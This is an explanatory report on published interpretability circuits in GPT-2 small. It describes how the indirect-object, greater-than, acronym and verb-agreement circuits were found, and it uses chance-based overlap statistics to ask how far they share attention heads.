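# Shared components and combined coverage of the published circuits in GPT-2 small

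## What is a circuit in GPT-2 small, and how is one found?

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models and much smaller than today's commercial language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). OpenAI trained it on WebText, a dataset the company never released. The model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, describes WebText as 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit.

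A circuit in GPT-2 small is a subset of the model's parts, or of the connections between them, that carries out one narrow task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. Researchers have published about a dozen of these circuits since 2022. Because GPT-2 small is small, it has become a standard test subject for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and internal activity.

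Most of these studies examine one task at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) mentions a larger goal, which it calls "speculative", of understanding whole models, perhaps by describing all their circuits and how they compose. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how often circuits reuse the same parts. If the same parts recur across tasks and do the same job each time, each new task takes less work to explain than the last. Otherwise, the number of explanations grows with the number of tasks, and ordinary text contains a great many. It also depends on coverage, meaning how much of the model the circuits found so far account for together.

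### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, adds a vector for the token's position, and passes the result through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP). The documentation for Hugging Face's *GPT-2* lists these settings, along with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer. The model has 156 components in total, made up of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

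The components pass information to one another through a running vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any layer, the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added, so a head in layer 2 can pass information directly to a head in layer 9. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

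Attention heads move information between token positions, and each has two separable parts. The query-key part compares the current position with itself and every earlier one to produce the attention pattern, a set of weights that determines which positions the head draws information from. The output-value part determines what the head extracts from those positions and in what form it adds the result to the current position. For example, a head that attends to "Mary" from the end of a sentence, and whose output-value part copies names, will raise the logit of "Mary". The same head could carry something other than a name in another sentence, because the content it moves also depends on what earlier components have added to the residual stream.

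An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons (Modular, *Step 01*), applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to 768. One common reading, which Conmy and colleagues mention, treats these layers as a memory that holds properties of the inputs. MLPs have been harder to interpret than heads, and the early circuit work largely left them alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) published the first large circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They intervened only on heads while tracing it, even though the model could not do their task at all once they removed every MLP after the first.

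Heads and MLPs differ greatly in size, so the share of the model that a list of components covers depends on how many of each it includes. Each head works in 64 dimensions (768 divided by 12) and has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs.

| Part | Arithmetic | Weights | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 4 × 768 × 64 | 196,608 | 0.16% |
| All 144 heads | 144 × 196,608 | 28,311,552 | 22.8% |
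| One MLP layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4,718,592 | 3.8% |
| All 12 MLP layers | 12 × 4,718,592 | 56,623,104 | 45.5% |
| Token and position embeddings | (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 | 39,383,808 | 31.6% |
| Biases and layer norms | remainder | 121,344 | 0.1% |
| Whole model | | 124,439,808 | 100% |

The total matches the exact figure in the *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. The final matrix that produces the logits adds no parameters because it reuses the token embeddings. One MLP layer has as many weights as 24 heads. A circuit of 20 heads therefore contains 13% of the components but only about 3% of the weights, and adding a single MLP layer would more than double its share of the weights.

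### From a task to a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers first treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the 156 components plus the input and the final logits, 158 in all, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that could receive its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives the same total: 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. Wang and colleagues used a finer graph, with a separate node for each head at each token position, so their circuit of 26 heads, 18% of the model's 144, made up 1.1% of the graph.

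The search starts with a task and a metric. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends metrics like logit difference because most components' effects add roughly linearly in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that logit difference can pick out components that work against the right answer. For the greater-than task, in which the model must complete a span of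 years with a later year, researchers instead compare the total probability of valid endings with that of invalid ones.

Researchers then pair each clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that has the same form but lacks the information that decides the answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. For greater-than, they change the last two digits of the starting year to 01.

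Researchers then use activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing an activation with its value from the other. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second component can do the same job.

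Ablation, a cruder method related to patching, replaces an activation with a stand-in value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. These prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a run on another input, so that every value is one the network actually produces.

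The choice affects what a circuit can contain. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference prompts. In IOI, a component that only signals that a name comes next would do so in the reference prompts too, so averaging would preserve its contribution and give the search no evidence for including it. An IOI circuit found this way explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. The combined coverage of circuits found this way has the same limitation.

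To find connections as well as components, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates the effect of one sending head on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original value, except the sender, which gets its value from the new prompt. MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual. Record what the receiver would compute under these conditions.
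3. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to that recorded value and let everything downstream respond. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the path.

Because the other heads are frozen in the second step, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. The search began with the logits as the receiver and identified the heads that influenced them most. Those heads' queries became the next receiver, and the search continued backwards through the model.

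What remains is to test whether the candidate circuit does the job alone. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value, and compute

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted baseline. Other definitions are in use. Wang and colleagues compared the two scores without a baseline and reported that their IOI circuit, with a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, reached 87% of the model's performance. These conventions can disagree about the same circuit. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the corrupted baseline −1. The simple ratio gives 75% and the normalised formula gives 80%.

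A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which would be enough, so each passes the faithfulness test alone. They therefore also require circuits to be complete and minimal. A circuit is complete if it and the full model behave alike even after the same components are knocked out of both. It is minimal if every component in it matters under some such knockout. Checking completeness takes a lot of computation because the number of possible knockouts grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

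### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the model's output distribution moves from the original, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. ACDC deletes the edge for good if the increase is below a threshold τ, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On greater-than, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC is known to have trouble finding components that push against the right answer. In IOI it missed such heads when it optimised logit difference, and it recovered them under KL divergence only at very small thresholds. A head's absence from an ACDC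 circuit is therefore weak evidence that the task doesn't involve it.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of patching each edge without patching the edges one by one. Plain EAP multiplies the difference between the sender's corrupted and clean outputs by the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. This gives a linear estimate of the change in loss for every edge at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails when the gradient is close to zero at the clean input but a larger change would affect the loss. EAP-IG addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts (five in the original experiments). A greedy search then assembles a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Averaging the gradient made a large difference on subject-verb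 agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit until it had 1,000 edges, while the other methods gave a high score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness.

ACDC and EAP-IG can return very different circuits for the same behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran both on the same graph with a faithfulness target of 0.9, using a score based on KL divergence. For greater-than they roughly agreed, with 84 edges from ACDC and 100 from EAP-IG. For IOI, ACDC needed 211 edges and EAP-IG needed 1,000, but ACDC used almost 12,000 forward passes to find its smaller circuit.

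Scores for IOI vary just as much. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when logit difference was the objective. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limited EAP to 5% of the edges on several variants of the task, and the resulting circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the same type of prompt used to find them. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the result also depends on how the graph is defined and how edges are selected. A published circuit therefore reflects the procedure that produced it as well as GPT-2 small, so some of the disagreement between any two circuits will come from the procedure.

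### Comparing circuits

Two simple measures describe how far circuits share parts. Take two invented circuits of five heads each:

- Circuit A: 1.2, 3.4, 5.6, 7.8, 9.10
- Circuit B: 1.2, 4.4, 5.6, 8.8, 9.10

The two circuits share three heads (1.2, 5.6 and 9.10) and contain seven distinct heads in total. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits, is 3/7, or 0.43. A component's recurrence count is the number of circuits that include it, so the three shared heads have a count of 2 and the other four have a count of 1.

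The measured overlap between two circuits depends partly on their sizes. Two random sets of five heads out of 144 would share 0.17 heads on average, so an overlap of three is far above chance. Two random sets of 50 heads would share about 17 and have a Jaccard overlap of around 0.2, even with no common mechanism. A five-head circuit that lies entirely inside a 50-head one has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1. Overlap also doesn't establish that the shared parts do the same thing in both circuits. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

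More reuse also means less coverage when the total size of the circuits is fixed. That total equals the number of distinct components in their union multiplied by the average recurrence count (in the example, 10 = 7 × 1.43). Twelve circuits of 20 components each would make 240 entries. If each component appeared in two circuits on average, the union would contain 120 of the model's 156 components, and if each appeared in six, it would contain 40. Heavy reuse would make further tasks easier to explain but leave more of the model outside the circuits. A component in the union has been explained only for the prompts on which it was studied, so measuring coverage requires both counting components and testing how well the model still predicts ordinary text when only the circuits are left intact.

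## How do the indirect object and greater-than circuits work, and what do they share?

Developers of automatic search methods often check them against circuits that researchers traced by hand. In GPT-2 small, these are usually the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls them an "imperfect reference standard" because nobody knows the true circuit for either task. It also reports that the hand-traced circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than automatically found circuits of the same size. Both circuits come with a list of heads and an account of what the heads do, so we can compare the heads' functions as well as check which heads appear in both.

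### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject is "John" and the indirect object is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the indirect object an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the subject in 99.3% of sentences.

The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the remaining one. The circuit does roughly this, starting at the second "John", where it detects that the name has appeared before.

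The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit detects the repeated "John" by two routes. In the first, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first. In the second, a previous-token head at "went" records that the token before it was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" uses this record to attend to "went". Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that, after a sequence A B … A, attend to B and raise its logit. Predicting "went" would not help in IOI, so the rest of the circuit instead uses information in the induction head's output about the position of the first "John".

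Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on other sentences. When the names were in different positions in those sentences, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the next class of heads in the same way. When the names differed but their positions matched, the drop was less than 8% as large.

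The next class, the S-inhibition heads, acts at the final "to". These heads attend mainly to the second "John" and use the information left there to alter the queries of later heads so that those heads avoid "John". Their output contains two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position. When the name signal came from unrelated names, the logit difference fell from its normal value of 3.55 to 2.45. When only the position signal pointed to the wrong place, it fell to −0.99, meaning that the model preferred "John". Adding text before the two names had no effect, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John".

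Finally, name mover heads at "to" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general by passing names through each head's output-value part and checking whether the same name came out among the top five logits. It did more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The last two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. They found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They classed as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other class and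 had an effect above 2% after the knockout, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to the subject.

| Class | Heads | Position | Job in IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
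| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and point to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | replace the name movers if they fail |

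Some heads fit their assigned classes less clearly than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

### How well the IOI circuit passes its tests

The circuit is fairly faithful, with 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it fails the harder test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did behave alike when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of the circuit's heads or a whole class at once. But when a greedy search chose heads one at a time to make the gap between the two as large as possible, the largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets found this way, heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, mixes three classes and has no obvious meaning. Heads outside the circuit evidently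 make a large difference once certain circuit heads are removed, and nobody has described what they do.

The circuit passes the minimality test, though some heads barely pass. For every head, there is some knockout after which removing that head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. With the other three induction heads already knocked out, removing 5.5 cut the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, and removing 6.9 cut it from 1.46 to 0.97. Removing backup head 9.0, after knocking out the name movers and negative heads, only changed it from 0.45 to 0.41.

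A 13-head circuit is more faithful than the published 26-head circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues tested one with only the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate-token classes. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26 heads. But under random knockouts, its performance diverged from the full model's, while the larger circuit's stayed close. The other 13 heads are included to make the circuit more complete and aren't needed for faithfulness.

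The circuit includes only attention heads, and the analysis leaves all 12 MLP layers running, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads and the MLPs together. Those 26 heads hold 4.1% of the model's weights, less than a tenth of what the MLP layers hold. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role in IOI to later work.

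### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced the greater-than circuit in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Their prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns in place of "war". GPT-2 small splits a year like 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The prompts exclude years that are a single token. Over 10,000 prompts, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones averaged 81.7%.

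Like the IOI work, the greater-than search used path patching to work backwards from the logits. Its corrupted prompts had a start year ending in 01. The largest direct contributions to the logits came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP takes input only from its own position, so attention heads must move information about the start year to the final "17" before the MLPs there can use it. Tracing the inputs of MLP 9 led back to head 9.1, and tracing those of MLP 8 led to heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

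At the last position, these heads attend to "32". To see what they write there, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the heads' outputs by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The heads raised the logit of the start year more than that of any other token in the vocabulary, so a model that relied on them alone would tend to predict that the war lasted from 1732 to 1732.

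The MLPs turn this signal into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the 50 years that follow it, which limits the war to a plausible length. MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its paths through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

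The comparison is spread over many neurons as well as several layers. A single neuron can't perform it, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of boosts and penalties, and the right pattern changes with the start year. Adding the contributions of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 gave a rough version of greater-than, and adding those of 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

How the MLPs use the start year is less clear. Hanna and colleagues plotted the relevant heads' outputs in two dimensions and found them arranged in order of year. This ordering seemed a promising way to compare numbers, but ablating those dimensions hardly affected the model. Even after they erased all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference was still 64.7%.

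Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later examined the same task with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the MLPs with a large set of learned features. It also found features that promote larger years, but some did so almost regardless of the start year, unlike the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied. Another feature was active only for start years ending in 06 to 14. Goodfire picked its features from a single prompt with the start year 1711, which may account for part of the difference. Both studies attribute the comparison to the MLPs but divide the computation into different pieces.

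### Which heads are in the greater-than list?

The greater-than paper is inconsistent about two of its heads. The text lists 7.10 and 8.11, but the captions of two figures refer to 7.11 and 8.10. This matters for a comparison with IOI because 8.10 is one of the S-inhibition heads and would add to the overlap.

The list of seven heads in the paper's text appears to be right. According to an appendix, 7.11 is not in the original circuit but is an extra head that the model uses for a related task. Other figures in the paper show 7.10 as a circuit head. A conference poster by Hanna and colleagues also lists 7.10 and 8.11, although it adds an eighth head, 6.1, which the paper includes only for the related task.

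These seven heads and four MLPs cover only the later part of the computation. When Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit, everything upstream of the seven heads still ran on the normal prompt. An appendix extends the circuit back to the input by adding heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and MLPs 0 to 3, although the queries of the seven heads still receive normal input. The auto_circuit software page *Greaterthan official* encodes this longer version as a benchmark, but simplifies it by connecting the queries of the later heads only to earlier MLPs, which avoids a very large number of edges. Two studies that report a comparison with "the greater-than circuit" may therefore have used different lists of components.

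### How well the greater-than circuit passes its tests

With corrupted input on every path outside the circuit, the probability difference was 72.7%. Hanna and colleagues give this as 89.5% of the original 81.7%, although the ratio is 89.0%. When they instead corrupted the circuit and gave normal input to everything else, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The extended circuit scored 71.5%.

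These tests are stricter than the IOI tests because the researchers also corrupted the MLP contributions that the circuit leaves out, but more lenient because the paper reports no search for damaging combinations of knockouts like the one the IOI circuit failed. The greater-than circuit may also have backup heads that nobody has looked for in this way.

Hanna and colleagues then tried the circuit on other prompts, with YY standing for the last two digits of the most recent year:

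| Prompt | What the model predicts | Does the circuit account for it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event that started in 17YY and ended in 17… | later years | yes, 98.8% of performance |
| A price range from 17YY to 17… dollars | larger numbers | mostly, 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17… | larger numbers | partly, 67.8% |
| An event that ended in 17YY and started in 17… | later years, wrongly | yes, over 90% |
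| An event that lasted from 7YY BC to 7… | larger numbers, wrongly | yes, over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17… | YY again | no |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16… | numbers on both sides of YY | no |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17… | often the last number plus one | no |

For the rising list of years, adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised the recovered performance to 90.3%. For the last three prompts, the model relied on a different set of heads and MLPs.

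The circuit does not track the logical relation between the numbers. It takes effect when a prompt describes an event that ended in 1732 and started in an unknown year, where the correct answer is an earlier year, but not for "1732 is smaller than 17", where the correct answer is a larger number. The first five prompts all look like the ranges and rising sequences in which a larger number usually comes next. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. The table is evidence that GPT-2 small reuses one set of components across several closely related prompts, including some that it answers incorrectly.

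### What the two lists have in common

The IOI list has 26 heads and the greater-than list has seven. Two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are in both. That gives a Jaccard overlap of 2/31, or 0.06.

An overlap of two heads is unremarkable. If someone drew the seven greater-than heads at random from the model's 144, an average of 26 × 7 / 144 = 1.26 of them would also be in the IOI list. The chance of drawing none from that list is the number of ways to choose seven heads from the 118 outside it, divided by the number of ways to choose seven from all 144, which is 24%. The chance of drawing exactly one is 39%, which leaves 37% for two or more.

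The greater-than heads are all in layers 5 to 9, so a fairer comparison would draw the same number of heads from each layer as the real circuit has. This makes little difference, raising the expected overlap to 1.42 and the chance of two or more shared heads to 43%.

The choice of which heads to count in each circuit matters more. The extended greater-than circuit includes head 0.1, which is also a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit, and the IOI list is half as long without its backup heads and other minor members.

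| IOI list | Greater-than list | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 7 heads | 5.5, 6.9 | 1.26 | 37% |
| 26 heads | 10 heads | 0.1, 5.5, 6.9 | 1.81 | 26% |
| 13 heads | 7 heads | 5.5, 6.9 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 13 heads | 10 heads | 0.1, 5.5, 6.9 | 0.90 | 5% |

The last row is close to a conventional threshold for significance, but it is the most favourable of four pairings, and there is no prior reason to choose it over the others. The count alone doesn't show that the model reuses heads across these two tasks more than chance would predict.

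The count also can't show whether the circuits share MLPs, because the IOI search excluded them. This gap is large because MLP layers contain so many weights. The shorter greater-than circuit has only 11 components, but four are MLP layers, so it contains 16% of the model's weights, about four times as much as the IOI circuit. MLP 0 is probably shared, although the published lists can't show this. It belongs to the extended greater-than circuit, and the model fails at IOI without it.

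### Do heads 5.5 and 6.9 do the same job in both?

Both shared heads are induction heads in the IOI circuit, and an induction head would be useful in greater-than as well. At the final "17", it would attend to "32", the token that followed the earlier "17", and raise its logit. Hanna and colleagues observed their heads doing exactly this, though they described them as identifying the start year.

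Good evidence suggests that heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads outside IOI too. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated twice, where the only way to predict the second half is to copy the first. Both heads were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

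The other greater-than heads fit the same description. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small as 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Four of these are among the seven greater-than heads, compared with 0.24 expected by chance. The probability of four or more matching by chance is about 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,900 if heads are drawn only from layers 5 to 9. This overlap is much stronger evidence than the overlap with IOI. It suggests that the greater-than circuit gets its start year largely from the model's general mechanism for copying repeated text, and that the two circuits overlap because IOI uses part of the same mechanism.

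The length of the repeated text might also explain why head 5.1 is in the greater-than circuit but not the IOI circuit. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while 5.1 specialises in longer repeats, and that this holds on a random sample of ordinary text. The greater-than prompt repeats three tokens in a row, "the year 17", before the prediction. In the IOI example, the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long.

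Although head 5.5 attends in the same way in both tasks, each circuit uses its output differently. Greater-than uses the token that the head copies, "32". In IOI, the copied token would be "went", but the circuit uses the position of the first "John" instead. Wang and colleagues note that this differs from the known function of induction heads, and they did not work out how the heads produce the position signal. Head 5.5 may perform one operation whose output later components read in two ways, or its output may contain two separate kinds of information.

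Neither paper tests whether the heads do the same thing in both tasks. The greater-than experiments couldn't have shown this, because every prompt repeats the first two digits of the start year. An induction head and a head that specifically attends to start years would both attend to the "32" in "1732". One could distinguish them by ending the prompt with "to the year 18", which removes the match with "17", and checking whether the heads still attend to "32". Any two-digit ending would then be valid, so this would test the heads' attention and not the model's answer.

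One result counts against the simple induction account. In "1732 is smaller than 17", the "17" repeats and the model predicts "32", as induction would, but Hanna and colleagues report that the model used other heads for this prompt. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 respond to any repeated token, they should have been active here too. The paper shows only the model's output probabilities for this prompt and doesn't identify the other heads, so it is hard to tell how serious the conflict is.

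The overlap of two heads may also be an undercount. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which in greater-than would have to mark "32" as the token that follows "17". *Talking Heads* (2024) gives the connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5 as its example of this arrangement. Head 4.11 is in the IOI circuit but not in the greater-than circuit. The greater-than search would have had trouble finding it, because changing 1732 to 1701 leaves the "17" in place. A previous-token head therefore writes the same thing in both versions, and patching one into the other changes nothing. The IOI search replaced the names, so it could detect such heads. If 4.11 and 2.2, both previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, do support greater-than, the two circuits share four heads, and the difference between the lists comes partly from the choice of corrupted prompt.

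A head's absence from a class in the IOI table is also weak evidence that it lacks that class's behaviour. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored all the heads again and found many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. If a head ranked in the top ten for either of the first two behaviours and the IOI work had left it unlabelled, the study gave it the matching label. The IOI classes record which heads mattered for IOI, and the model has more heads of the same kinds available for other tasks.

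Head 0.1, the extra match in the extended list, seems less likely to play the same role in both circuits. In IOI it attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name. In greater-than it acts at the position of "32", where there is normally no earlier "32", and its output feeds the early MLPs that prepare the start year for the later heads. If both descriptions are right, the head is in the two circuits for different reasons.

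## Which other circuits have been published, and which heads recur?

The IOI and greater-than circuits share about as many heads as two random lists of the same sizes would, but that compares only two tasks. Researchers have also named heads in GPT-2 small for acronyms, verb agreement, multiple-choice questions, sequences of numbers and months, and days of the week. Across all seven lists, only three heads appear three times: 5.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Another 16 appear twice and 39 appear once. Some lists are much better supported than others, which affects how much these counts mean.

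### Acronyms and verb agreement

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, traced the circuit that continues a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". They used 800 invented acronyms that the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as WVZ for "The Wreck Vibe Zipper". On average, the logit of the correct letter was 2.22 higher than that of the next-best capital letter.

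"How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?" patches in activations from three kinds of corrupted prompt, which change the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written. Patching from prompts with a different current word identified heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which the paper calls letter movers. These heads attend to the capital at the start of the word and copy it to the output. Head 8.11 matters most. When every head was ablated, restoring 8.11 raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2.

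Changing the earlier words revealed a weaker route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token and pass information about a word's capital letter to the next word. Head 5.8 then moves it to the end of the prompt, with help from 8.11 and 10.10. Patching this route has a much smaller effect because the model can get the same information more easily from the letters already written. Four of the circuit's eight heads are included only because of these small effects.

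When all other heads were mean-ablated, the eight heads produced a slightly larger logit difference than the full model. The circuit is probably still incomplete. The model has to know which word comes first to write the first letter, and García-Carrasco and colleagues found that it gets much of this information from how much attention heads pay to the start of the text, which generally decreases further into the prompt. All their prompts have the same layout, so mean ablation would preserve this signal, and the circuit could be missing the heads that supply it.

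The evidence for the verb agreement circuit is much weaker. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tested whether the model prefers "walks" to "walk" after a subject like "Alice". He ranked heads by the effect of patching each one, then added them one at a time, keeping those that improved accuracy. This gave a base circuit of 12 heads: 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6, 6.0, 9.4, 10.0, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.7. The circuit chose the right verb form 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model and 50% for random guessing, so it kept 15 of the model's 20 points above chance.

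Even that may overstate how well the circuit handles agreement, because the subject in the base task is always singular, so a circuit that favoured "walks" after any subject would do well. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", Africa expanded the circuit to 23 heads, but it scored only 53%, compared with 88% for the full model. On prompts that combined all the variations, such as negation and irregular verbs, the circuit grew to 125 of the model's 144 heads and scored 80%, compared with 100% for the full model. Africa also notes that many heads attend to the first token regardless of the grammar, and that this may be unrelated to agreement.

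The search left out MLPs, which may explain some of the gap. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares several ways of ranking heads, found that patching attention heads alone failed to recover a sizeable part of the model's performance on agreement.

### Partial lists

For some tasks, researchers have identified important heads but not a full circuit. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) studies why GPT-2 models tend to answer "A" to multiple-choice questions whichever option is correct. In GPT-2 small, it finds that heads 8.1 and 10.8 contribute most to this bias. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend more to the "A" than to the letter of the correct option. The paper also links two neurons in MLP 9 to the bias.

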